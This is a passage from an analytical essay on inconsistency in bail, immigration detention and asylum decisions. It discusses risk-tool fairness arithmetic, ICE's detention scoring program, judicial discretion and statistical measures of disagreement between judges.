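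The county could bring the false alarm rates closer together, but it would have to give up calibration. Suppose it relabels 30 of Group A's 75 high-risk people as low risk, chosen at random, and 18 of them will be re-arrested while 12 will not. Group A's false alarm rate falls to 18 of 50, or 36 percent, close to Group B's 33 percent. But now 42 percent of the "low-risk" people in Group A will be re-arrested, compared with 20 percent in Group B, and the tool misses nearly half of Group A's reoffenders. Judges who noticed would start to discount the label for Group A, which could bring the disparity back.

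The proofs show only that unequal error rates don't prove a design fault, though they are sometimes taken as a complete defence of COMPAS. They take the reoffending rates as given. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, true offending was equal and only policing differed, so a tool calibrated to arrests would wrongly rate people in the more heavily policed one as more likely to offend. Northpointe's defence therefore depends on how well re-arrest measures crime.

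Some unequal errors are also avoidable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Skeem and colleagues, who found that a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. A toolmaker can fix this calibration failure by including sex in the model, if the law allows it.

The arithmetic also applies to judges. A judge who jails some defendants and releases others has a false alarm rate for each group, and the rates can't all match either. Without a tool, each judge settles this conflict privately, probably without knowing it exists, while a tool applies one choice to the whole county. That could be an improvement if officials make the choice openly. But a defendant in Group A who would have done well before some judges and badly before others now faces the same odds in every courtroom.

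### The same mistake in every office

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, examine what happens when one automated system replaces thousands of human decision-makers who each use their own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary". They argue that a single arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misclassifies, and that the moral problem arises when the same system, or several systems built from the same data, makes the same mistake about that person wherever they apply. A job applicant whom one manager rejects for an arbitrary reason can try elsewhere, but if every employer buys the same software, the applicant may never get an interview.

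Researchers call this sort of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. In a model of competing employers, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that each employer can gain by switching to the same, more accurate algorithm, yet the employers together hire worse people because they no longer make different mistakes.

Job applicants can try several employers, but defendants and asylum seekers usually can't choose who decides their case. Suppose judges wrongly refuse 20 of every 100 deserving applicants, and a shared tool would also wrongly refuse 20. If each applicant gets one decision, the number of wrongful refusals is the same, but they fall on different people. Which applicants the judges wrongly refuse is mostly a matter of luck, while the tool's errors depend on some recorded feature of the case. If that feature is linked to a particular nationality or illness, one group may bear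 most of the refusals.

The totals change when people get several chances and need to succeed only once. If two officials make independent mistakes at that rate, both will refuse only 4 of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2), but if both follow the tool, they will refuse the same 20. Disability claimants get a chance at each stage of a claim, and some asylum seekers see an asylum officer before a judge. A person arrested several times goes before several bail judges, and an error in the criminal record can reappear at every hearing.

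The figure of 4 is too optimistic, because officials already share mistakes. Suppose that any official would refuse 10 of the 100 people, perhaps because all officials rely on the same outdated list of jobs, and that the other 90 each have a one-in-nine chance of refusal at each stage. The first official still refuses 20 people, and the second reverses about 9 of those refusals, leaving about 11. If mistakes were fully independent, the second official would reverse 16.

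Repeated chances also help people who don't qualify. If each official wrongly approves 20 percent of weak claims and one approval is enough, two officials deciding independently will approve 36 percent. People who think wrongful grants are as bad as wrongful refusals will see little merit in variation between officials, but those who think it worse to deport a refugee than to admit someone who doesn't qualify will want to keep the two stages independent.

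An agency can get some of the consistency of an algorithm and some of the benefit of independent human judgment by using the tool at only one stage. Using it at every stage applies the same bias throughout, particularly if the reviewing official sees the earlier recommendation. The harm also depends on whether people can find the error. A shared error is in principle easier to fix than the scattered errors of a thousand officials, because one correction reaches everybody. But someone outside the agency usually has to be able to see the rules for the error to be found.

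### The immigration detention tool

The best-documented example of a government using such a tool for its own purposes is the Risk Classification Assessment, a computer program that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has had since 2012. When ICE arrests someone for an immigration violation and the law doesn't require detention, its officers decide whether to hold the person until the immigration case ends. The program rates the person's flight risk and danger to the public and recommends a decision. A supervisor makes the final decision, and the person can then ask an immigration judge for release on bond, which is money put up as a guarantee of return.

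Officials promoted the program as making detention decisions more uniform and rational. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) reports that the program recommended release only 0.6 percent of the time from July 2012 to December 2013, and that ICE officials frequently overrode even those recommendations. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the department's internal watchdog, called the program time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

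The scoring rules became public because two law and government professors sued for them. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that they waited more than six years from their first request to get the scoring tables, the training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They also asked for the evidence behind the weights and received none.

Officials can change a policy by editing the numbers in the tables. In January 2014 ICE lowered the threshold for a high danger rating from 12 points to 9, and removed the recommendation of bond for people with that rating and a medium or high flight risk. One stated aim was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. Officials were adjusting the tool to fit what officers already did, while its supporters had hoped it would change what officers did.

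In February 2015, ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now received 14 points, when 9 was enough for a high rating. Ties such as living with family or having a settled address could take off only 6. The score no longer counted whether someone had a lawyer, had permission to work or had a history of running away from the authorities. The program also stopped recommending bond for anyone. ICE made the danger rating more lenient by no longer counting minor traffic offences, two of which could previously have given someone a medium rating.

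The program also made a clear legal error. Evans and Koulish found that it classified people with certain removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. ICE then told these people that they couldn't ask a judge to review their detention. A careless officer could have made this mistake in their own cases, but the program made it wherever ICE used it.

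The best-known change came in 2017, under President Trump, when the program stopped recommending release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's statement that it had "removed the system recommendation of 'release'" to match an executive order. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, uses ICE's own data to date the change to 5 June 2017. The program could still refer a case to a supervisor without a recommendation, so the ABA Journal headline was slightly wrong. But ICE also cut those referrals by two-thirds, and the program began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

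Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date, reasoning that the mix of people ICE arrested was unlikely to have changed overnight. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Officers overrode the new detention recommendations only slightly more often than the old ones, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk score, and had no data on nationality or race.

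### What happened in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in February 2020, alleging that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone. Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted an injunction that March and set out the figures in his May 2020 opinion, *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
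|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| People the tool rated low on both risks: detained without bond | 465 of 874, or 53% | 310 of 322, or 96% |

The government denied that any such policy existed. It said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were skipping hearings. Hellerstein replied that neither factor could explain a sudden change in 2017 unless it had also changed suddenly then, which the government hadn't shown. Arrests of people with no criminal background had gone up. He ordered the office not to apply stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017.

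By the measures researchers use for noise, New York's decisions had become very consistent. When officers decided in favour of 29 percent of people, two officers with that average rate could have disagreed about as many as 58 percent of cases. After June 2017, they could have disagreed about fewer than 4 percent. The program's own low-risk ratings suggest that many of the decisions officers agreed on were wrong.

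It is unclear how much of this the software caused. Hausman attributes a halving of the national release rate to the June 2017 changes, whereas New York's rate fell by more than nine-tenths. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the New York office's own decisions caused a good deal of the drop. Later events also suggest this. In its *Motion to Enforce* (2020), NYCLU complained that ICE was still using the altered program months after the injunction. The two sides settled in March 2022, and according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE promised to consider release in every covered case, train its officers and report its results. Newsday reports that over the next three years, most of them under a different president, the office released 0.8 percent of people and set bond for 0.4 percent.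 In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that it was violating the settlement.

Defenders of algorithms can fairly say that the problem here was the detention policy, which officials could also have carried out with a memo. But a memo telling officers to stop releasing low-risk people would have invited a lawsuit if it leaked. Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes openly, whether or not they use an algorithm. The program also made each detention look like the result of an individual assessment, and the government relied on this in court, arguing that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool.

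The later hearing before an immigration judge is a rough test of the argument about shared mistakes. Evans and Koulish say these judges do not see the program's result. According to the plaintiffs in New York, judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people who reached a full bond hearing, though often after weeks or months in jail. If the judges had worked from the same recommendation, many of those people might have stayed in jail.

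That second check is now in doubt for reasons largely unrelated to software. The Trump administration says it can hold many immigrants without bond until their cases end. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against this policy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it.

ICE officers follow orders in a way that judges may not. Hausman notes that the officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, while judges in one study of criminal courts overrode more than half of such recommendations. The lesson therefore applies most directly to decision-makers who answer to the people who control the tool. Among the judges who decide asylum, bail and disability cases, this best describes immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and could find it hard to resist a recommendation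 from its software.

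## The case for judicial discretion and for other ways to make judges consistent

Some scholars oppose any remedy that would give officials the kind of control over judges that the detention tool gave ICE over its officers. They accept some variation as a consequence of judging people individually, and they think ordinary reforms, such as training and discussion among colleagues, can reduce the rest. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky asked whether the asylum system could become consistent without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) quotes his conclusion that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse".

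### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the result in advance for anyone who meets certain conditions, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a ban on driving faster than is reasonable, gives the judge a principle to apply to the facts. The disability grids are rules, and the asylum test of a "well-founded fear" of persecution is a standard. Rules are more predictable, but standards can take account of unusual circumstances. Lawyers have long argued over which is better, and *Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) is about that dispute.

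The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply. This favours rules for decisions that judges make very often, such as bail, because the cost of writing a rule is spread over many cases.

Bail also provides an example of a rule that works badly. Until a court settlement in 2019, Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, used a rigid schedule to set bail for minor offences. Suppose the schedule sets $500 for shoplifting, and police arrest two women for it on the same night. Both have clean records and relatives who will drive them to court. One pays and goes home, but the other can't pay and stays in jail. Every judge who follows the schedule will produce this result, so there is no noise, but the second woman is in jail only because she is poor. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*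 (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the schedule led to widespread detention of people on low incomes.

A supporter of rules could reply that the county needed a better rule. Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and detailed law, and a detailed rule could take income into account. This reply is strong where officials can list the relevant facts in advance, but that is difficult in asylum law. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, a study of asylum decisions at four levels, note that nobody has definitively defined persecution, because both persecution and people's understanding of it keep changing. A fixed list would exclude victims of any method its drafters had not thought of.

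### Information that never reaches the database

Judges also learn things at a hearing that a formula would miss. When Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of Harris County bail decisions that no good simple model could predict, every one involved a data error, charges in another county or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the database lacked. A judge who had to follow a formula would have decided those cases on incomplete or false information.

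This is a good argument for letting judges override a formula, but a weaker one for tolerating differences between judges. If two judges saw the same defendant, both could notice the sister who had come to court with him. When cases are assigned randomly, each judge should see about as many defendants with helpful sisters, so these sisters can't explain why one judge releases far more people than another. Perhaps only one judge asks about family. The defendant's freedom then depends on which judge he gets, and the obvious remedy is for both to ask.

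The success of the New York model that copied judges suggests that they can also misuse what they see. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report lawyers' complaints that a judge who has heard several lies from people of one nationality may begin to suspect everyone from that country. Databases don't record that suspicion either, and it is not evidence of whether the next applicant is lying.

Even so, the New York result concerns bail, where the main facts are on record. An asylum judge who relied only on the database would have to ignore most of the testimony.

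### Independence

Another objection to consistency programmes is that the people who run them can influence the standard judges must meet. Suppose a judge grants 60 percent of asylum claims in a court that averages 30 percent. An order to move closer to the average is not necessarily neutral, because the average may be wrong and officials can change it by replacing judges. A judge who had to match the national average for June 2026 would refuse nearly everyone.

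Ramji-Nogales and colleagues documented wide gaps between judges but still rejected quotas, partly for this reason. A quota would also reflect past conditions, so it might not rise quickly enough when a government began persecuting more people. And most countries send too few applicants to the United States for a reliable average.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also had a recent example of political control. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft removed five members of the Board of Immigration Appeals appointed by the previous, Democratic administration, and had single members decide most asylum appeals. The share of asylum appeals that applicants won fell from 37 percent in fiscal year 2001 to 13 percent the next year and 11 percent by 2005. The researchers could not say which rate was right, and the drop also coincided with greater fear of foreigners after the September 11 attacks. But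 the speed of the drop made them suspect that the Board had stopped being an effective check in many asylum cases.

Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to the gaps between judges by firing those they considered outliers. Many immigration judges have been fired under President Trump, though not necessarily for that reason. According to TRAC, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned during fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38 percent of the number employed when that period began. Satterthwaite and Kim (2026) argue in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies* that firings, loyalist replacements and pressure are turning the courts into an arm of deportation enforcement. Katz (2026) reports in *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* that judges believe the firings are influencing outcomes.

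TRAC's figures are consistent with that view. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Fear of dismissal can't explain the whole rise, because grant rates had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent under President Biden. Changes in the law and in the mix of applicants may also have contributed.

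These events show why judges need protection from dismissal, but not why claimants should have to accept large differences between judges. Margaret Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* (2008) describes arrangements ranging from strong managerial control to complete independence. When she wrote, the administrative law judges who decide disability claims were well protected, since their agency could not give them annual performance appraisals and could remove them only for good cause after a hearing. Yet in the Inspector General's figures, individual judges allow from 6 to 95 percent of cases. Some of that range must come from differences in caseload, but independence has clearly not made these judges decide alike.

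Managerial control has not done so either. Asylum officers need a supervisor's agreement for every decision, but in one regional office that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants while others granted it to as many as 68 percent.

### Disagreement as a way to find unclear law

Defenders of discretion can also argue that disagreement helps improve the law. Suppose one judge holds that repeated death threats amount to persecution and another holds that they do not. The losing sides appeal, and a higher court can settle the question for everyone. If both judges had used the same tool, it would have applied one answer from the start, and perhaps nobody would have noticed the question.

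This argument works only for disagreements about law. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that very few asylum appeals depended on the meaning of the statute, and they knew of no evidence that disputes about law explained the gaps in grant rates. The gaps could just as easily come from differences in how readily judges believe applicants. A higher court can't remove those differences with a ruling, and federal courts mostly defer to judges' findings about credibility.

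The appeals system may also be poorly suited to settling legal questions. In the Salvadoran family's Supreme Court case, the *Immigration Law Professors Amicus Brief* (2025) argued that the Board of Immigration Appeals lacks the structure and procedures to apply the law consistently. Even when an appeal settles a question, people who lost their cases earlier may already be back in the country they fled.

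### Claimants never agreed to a lottery

The most important reply to all these arguments is that the people harmed by variation between judges have no say in it. A company can often refuse to appoint an arbitrator it dislikes, but an asylum seeker has to accept the judge the clerk assigns. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compare this to a "spin of the wheel of chance", and the applicant's life may depend on it.

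Lotteries are a reasonable way to share something scarce, such as places at a popular school, among people with equal claims to it. But a refugee who meets the legal test does not take asylum away from another refugee, so there is no need to draw lots, even if the lottery is fair in the sense that everybody has the same chance of drawing a lenient judge.

Some claimants might prefer to keep the lottery. An applicant whom only three judges in ten would believe has some chance now, but would have none under a tool that followed the majority. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected some refugee advocates to oppose any attempt at consistency, for fear that politicians would use it to push all judges towards denial. That fear is reasonable at present grant rates, but it concerns which uniform standard officials would choose and does not show that luck is a good way to decide claims.

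### Peer review

The best experimental evidence on making officials consistent without prediction tools comes from restaurant inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County, Washington. The department randomly chose half of its food inspectors for peer review, while the others worked as usual. For 16 weeks, the chosen inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations on separate forms and then compared their answers.

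This design has two officials judge the same case at the same time, so it can measure disagreement that court records can't show. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the two inspectors cited major violations differently in 60 percent of the joint inspections. Becky Elias managed the county's food programme. The figure isn't comparable to a disagreement rate between judges, because an inspection covers many items and a difference on any one of them counts. But the inspectors often agreed about the risk to customers and still recorded it differently. The department used the results to write clearer standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently, and to train staff in those standards.

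Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out on their own. Inspectors in peer review found and scored 17 to 19 percent more violations, and the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink, though substantial differences remained. The county made peer review standard for all its inspectors, which ended the comparison with the control group, so the trial can't show how long the effect would last.

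Peer review might work less well for asylum judges than for restaurant inspectors. Two inspectors can look into the same refrigerator, but two judges who watch the same testimony may disagree about whether to believe it, and talking may not resolve the disagreement. Inspectors probably do better when they find more violations, but if peer review made all judges more suspicious of applicants, their decisions might become more consistent and less accurate.

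Canada has tried something similar with refugee claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues describe how, in the late 1990s, its Immigration and Refugee Board began looking for countries whose applicants' grant rates differed by more than 30 percentage points between two regional offices. When it found one, it checked whether its information about the country was current and encouraged decision-makers to discuss the difference. Over time, the number of countries with such gaps fell from over ten to one or two. This is encouraging, but the account comes from an interview with a Board official, and there was no control group. The gaps were also between offices, which can have similar average grant rates even if their members disagree widely.

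### Panels and training

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggested that judges with very high and very low grant rates should meet to work out why they differ. If talking did not explain the difference, the judges could hear several cases together, or in panels of three. The researchers also wanted at least two Board members to review each asylum appeal.

To estimate how panels could affect consistency, suppose a court is large, the clerk picks judges at random, and each panel member votes as they would have decided alone.

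| Share of judges who would grant the claim | Chance that a panel of three grants it | Chance that two single judges would differ | Chance that two panels would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 18% | 5% |
| 70% | 78% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 42% | 34% |

Panels remove most of the luck in cases where nearly all judges agree, but none of it where judges are evenly split. They also push results towards the majority view, so an applicant whom 30 percent of judges would believe is less likely to win before a panel than before a single judge. Panels also need three times as many judges for each case, and the system is already short of judges. When Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wrote, 215 immigration judges were receiving more than 300,000 cases a year.

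Panel members also influence each other. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite Richard Revesz's 1997 study of a federal appeals court, in which judges were significantly more likely to vote against an environmental rule when at least two of the panel's three judges had been appointed by a president whose party would be expected to oppose it. A litigant's chances in that court still depended on which panel happened to hear the case.

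The evidence for training is weaker. Asylum officers took a five-week course and then had four hours set aside for training each week, while immigration judges had gone three years without an in-person training conference by early 2006. The officers' grant rates still varied enormously. Training may have reduced the variation, but nobody has a comparison group to test this.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also recommended stricter hiring, more law clerks and government-paid lawyers for applicants who can't afford one. Among people whose cases came from the asylum office, 46 percent of those with lawyers won in immigration court, compared with 16 percent of those without. Lawyers turn down weak cases, which accounts for some of the gap. More staff might help if haste makes judges rely on their first impressions. However, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports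 that backlogs and differences between judges both grew, but found no definitive link between the two.

Any of these reforms could be used to pressure judges if the wrong people ran it. In 2007 the outgoing director of the office that runs the immigration courts said it was developing a programme for judges to observe and mentor each other, and was closely supervising judges with unusually high or low grant rates. A judge whose employer can dismiss her may take a friendly conversation about her grant rate as a warning. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wanted Congress to move the immigration courts and the Board out of the Justice Department into an independent agency, with Board members serving terms of ten to fifteen years. Congress has not done so.

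## Asylum: what differences in grant rates prove

Software, training and panels are worth their cost in the asylum courts only if the choice of judge determines the outcome of a large share of cases. The evidence people usually cite comes from Miami, where Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that in the early 2000s one immigration judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88 percent. In Los Angeles, the rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 9 to 81 percent among 23 judges who had each heard at least 50 of their cases.

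Later figures are similar. *Asylum* (2016), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covers 595,795 applications completed over twenty years. It estimated that a representative applicant's chance of success would vary between judges by 47 percentage points for voluntary applications and by 57 points for applications made as a defence against deportation. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports grant rates ranging from 4.8 to 97.1 percent among San Francisco judges and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent among New York judges. Meanwhile, the national rate fell from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later and 5.5 percent in June 2026.

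All the comparisons between judges here are gaps in grant rates. The disagreement rate, which is the share of cases that two judges would decide differently, matters more to an applicant. If the judges hear similar cases, the gap between their grant rates gives only the minimum disagreement rate.

### From gaps to disagreement

Suppose two judges hear the same 100 applications, and the first grants 20 while the second grants 60. At those grant rates, they could disagree about as few as 40 cases, if the second judge also grants all of the first judge's 20, or as many as 80, if the second grants none of them.

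In general, let the judges grant shares *p* and *q*, and let *a* be the share that both would grant. The first judge alone grants *p* − *a* and the second alone grants *q* − *a*, so

disagreement rate = *p* + *q* − 2*a*.

The overlap *a* can't exceed the smaller of the two grant rates, so the lowest possible disagreement rate is |*p* − *q*|. The highest occurs when the judges overlap as little as their rates allow, and it equals *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. The law professor Fischman proved in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that the grant rates alone can't narrow these limits.

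| The two judges' grant rates | Gap | Possible disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 40 points | 40% to 80% |
| 50% and 50% | none | 0% to 100% |
| 5.5% and 5.5% | none | 0% to 11% |
| 5% and 88% (Miami) | 83 points | 83% to 93% |

When two judges receive similar cases, the gap between their grant rates is the lowest their disagreement rate can be. If the two Miami judges did receive similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants. People who defend the courts sometimes object that the gap isn't a disagreement rate. They are right, but the objection doesn't help them much because the disagreement rate can't be lower than the gap.

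The Miami figure compares the court's two most extreme judges, and few applicants would be assigned to one or the other. Without the highest and lowest judges, the range is still 71 points in Miami and 50 in Los Angeles, but these ranges also compare extremes, so they are a poor guide to the difference between two typical judges.

Chance widens such ranges a little. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) covers judges with at least 100 decisions. If its 79 New York judges had been identical and had decided only 100 cases each, chance would typically have put about 24 percentage points between the highest and lowest grant rates. The actual range was 89 points, and most judges decide far more than 100 cases, so chance can't explain much of it.

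Time is a bigger problem for TRAC's ranges, because each one pools six years of decisions. A judge who retired in 2022 worked when about half of applicants won, while one who started in 2025 worked when about a fifth did. Two judges who think alike could easily differ by 30 percentage points for this reason. Comparisons between courts are even less reliable, as TRAC warns, because Miami hears the Cuban cases and San Francisco hears many of the Indian ones. A low rate in Atlanta may partly reflect who applies there.

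GAO's 47 points are also the distance between judges near the two extremes. Auerbach and Sobel explain that the auditors built an interval meant to contain 95 percent of judges and reported its width. If judges' grant rates roughly follow a bell curve, an interval that wide implies a typical gap of 13 or 14 points between two judges picked at random. Two judges disagree at least as often as their grant rates differ, so a randomly chosen pair would typically disagree about at least one average applicant in eight.

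It is hard to guess how much more often real judges disagree than the minimum implied by their grant rates. Fischman gives an example from the Supreme Court, where the answer is known because the justices all vote on the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29 percent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. They actually disagreed in 41 percent, fairly close to the minimum, even though they are widely regarded as opposites.

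Asylum judges may disagree in more cases than the difference between their grant rates proves. Fischman notes that when the parties to lawsuits settle the obvious cases, the remaining ones can be so evenly balanced that judges no longer agree on which are stronger. Something similar should happen in asylum, because asylum officers have already granted many of the strongest voluntary applications before a judge sees the rest.

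### Wrong decisions and open cases

Two judges can reach opposite results without either making a mistake if the law allows both. Fischman calls such a case indeterminate, and counts a decision as an error only if it conflicts with a result the law requires. In asylum cases, he applies both terms to findings of fact, such as whether the applicant is telling the truth, as well as to readings of the statute. Nobody can observe how often cases are indeterminate or how often judges make errors, but the grant rates rule out some combinations of the two.

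Suppose three judges with similar caseloads grant asylum in 20, 40 and 70 percent of cases. Assume for now that every case has one right answer, and that 40 of every 100 applicants deserve asylum. Then for every 100 applicants, the first judge must have wrongly refused at least 20, and the third must have wrongly accepted at least 30. The second might have made no mistakes. On average, the three judges are wrong in at least 16.7 percent of cases. Any other number of deserving applicants would raise this minimum. If it were 50, for example, the minimum would be 20 percent.

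If the law leaves 20 of the 100 cases open and requires a grant in 40 others, a judge could grant asylum in 40 to 60 cases without error. The strictest judge is still wrong at least 20 times, but the minimum for the most generous judge falls to 10, so the average falls to 10 percent. If the law leaves 50 cases open and requires a grant in 20, all three judges could be right every time.

| Share of cases the law leaves open | Lowest possible average error rate |
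|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

Joining such points gives Fischman's "indeterminacy-error curve". The combination of indeterminacy and error for these three judges must lie on or above it. If the judges are never wrong, then the law decides at most half of their cases, and if the law always has an answer, then they get at least a sixth of their cases wrong.

Fischman drew the curve for the New York immigration court, using cases from 2003. To make the judges' caseloads comparable, he used a single court, year and nationality, and left out people who had asked for asylum only after the government tried to deport them. This gave him 2,593 Chinese applicants. Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ran from 2 to 89 percent, and the judges were spread fairly evenly across that range rather than clustered in the middle with a few outliers. After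 allowing for sampling error, two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed in 26.6 to 51.7 percent of the cases.

If each of those applicants had one legally correct result, the judges got at least 20 percent of the cases wrong. If the law allowed either result in a fifth of the cases, they got at least 10 percent wrong. All the judges could have been right only if the law allowed either result in at least 84 percent of the cases, which is implausible because Congress wrote the statute to tell judges whom to protect.

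Someone who thinks that most asylum cases have right answers should conclude from these numbers that there are many errors for a decision aid to remove. Someone who thinks that many cases are open, as Fischman says Legomsky does, should expect the aid to make results more uniform but not more correct, because an open case has no right answer. In those cases the aid would be making a choice that judges now make, and officials would have to defend that choice openly. Treating people alike could still make the aid worth having, but that is a smaller benefit than removing errors.

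The curve gives only a minimum, because it can't register an error that all 27 judges share.

### When a second judge sees the same case

A second judge's decision in the same case can narrow Fischman's limits, but grant rates can't. In Canada, refugee claimants refused by the Immigration and Refugee Board can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case gets a full hearing, which may be before a different judge. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) uses the second decision to check the first.

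Suppose that first-stage judges A and B each let through 12 claimants out of 100. Eight of A's 12 then win before a later judge, but only four of B's do. Random assignment gave A and B equally strong groups of claimants, and they were equally strict, so A must have been better at picking out the claims that other judges find strong. If judges differed only in strictness, A and B would have let through the same sort of claimants, who would have done equally well at the second stage.

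No third judge reviews the second-stage judges, so Norris checked them by comparing each one's approval rates for claimants who had come through a very lenient first judge and for those who had come through a strict one. The second group should contain stronger claims. A second-stage judge who can tell strong claims from weak ones will approve a noticeably larger share of that group, while one who is close to guessing will approve about the same share of both.

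Norris built these comparisons into a statistical model in which every claim has a certain strength, each judge perceives it with some error, and each approves the claims that seem to exceed a personal threshold. The threshold measures the judge's strictness, and the size of the error measures the judge's inconsistency. He found that two judges who approve the same share of claimants would disagree about 13.2 percent of all claimants, and that each would reject 57.6 percent of those the other approves.

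Both numbers describe the same judges, and they are consistent because the judges approve so few people. If each judge approves about 11.5 claimants in 100 and they disagree on 13.2, then each approves 6.6 whom the other would refuse, which is more than half of 11.5. Two judges who each approved 11.5 claimants in 100 at random would disagree on about 20 and agree on about 80. The real judges agreed on about 87, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

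A table of grant rates would show none of this disagreement, because Norris was comparing judges with equal rates. Any differences in strictness would add to it. Norris cites a 1974 experiment that suggests the same thing about American sentencing. Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 federal judges identical case files and found that the judges' sentences varied widely, but that consistently harsh or lenient judges accounted for little of the variation.

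In the Canadian court, the disagreement mostly hurt people with good claims who were assigned the wrong first judge. Norris estimated that if every claimant had received a full hearing, 19.4 percent would have overturned their refusals, compared with the 6 percent who did. That is about 7,700 more families between 1995 and 2012. He also found that judges became much more consistent during their first year, and that heavy workloads made newer judges, but not experienced ones, less consistent. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which let a committee of legal experts block unqualified candidates, were more consistent too. Retaining experienced judges, giving new judges fewer cases and screening candidates would each cost less than an algorithm.

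The method's main weakness is its assumption that claims can be ranked from weakest to strongest. If one judge cares mostly about torture and another mostly about whether the claimant could live safely elsewhere in the country, Norris's model counts their differences as mistakes. He thinks simple errors of perception explain more of the disagreement than differences in judicial philosophy, but he calls the evidence for this suggestive. As a useful check on the model, he asked refugee lawyers to rate the judges, and their ratings were consistent with his estimates.

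The Canadian percentages don't apply to immigration judges in Miami, who hear the testimony themselves. But the percentages show that judges with identical grant rates can still disagree on many cases, so a programme that only pushed American judges towards the same grant rate could leave many of the arbitrary differences between them.

### Comparing judges who sat on the same day

Two statisticians, Auerbach and Sobel, present the most serious challenge to the American studies. They argue that earlier researchers compared judges who couldn't have received the same cases, then treated gaps in grant rates as a measure of disagreement. Auerbach and Sobel had no second judge's decisions to compare, so they tried to estimate how often a second judge would have agreed with the first.

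The analysis began with voluntary applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. It excluded people who sought asylum as a defence against deportation, because they usually know who their judge is before they apply, and those assigned a very strict judge may decide not to. Defensive applicants before strict judges could therefore differ from those before lenient ones, even if judges were assigned at random.

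For each application, they took the first judge assigned, even if somebody else finished the case. They then picked an alternate at random from the other judges holding preliminary hearings in that court on the same day. This gave them 92,218 applications, each with an assigned judge and a plausible alternate. A flexible statistical model estimated the chance that each of the two would have granted the application, based on facts such as the applicant's nationality and language, the date of the hearing, and the judge's career and past decisions. They left out whether the applicant had a lawyer, because an applicant might hire one after finding out who the judge is.

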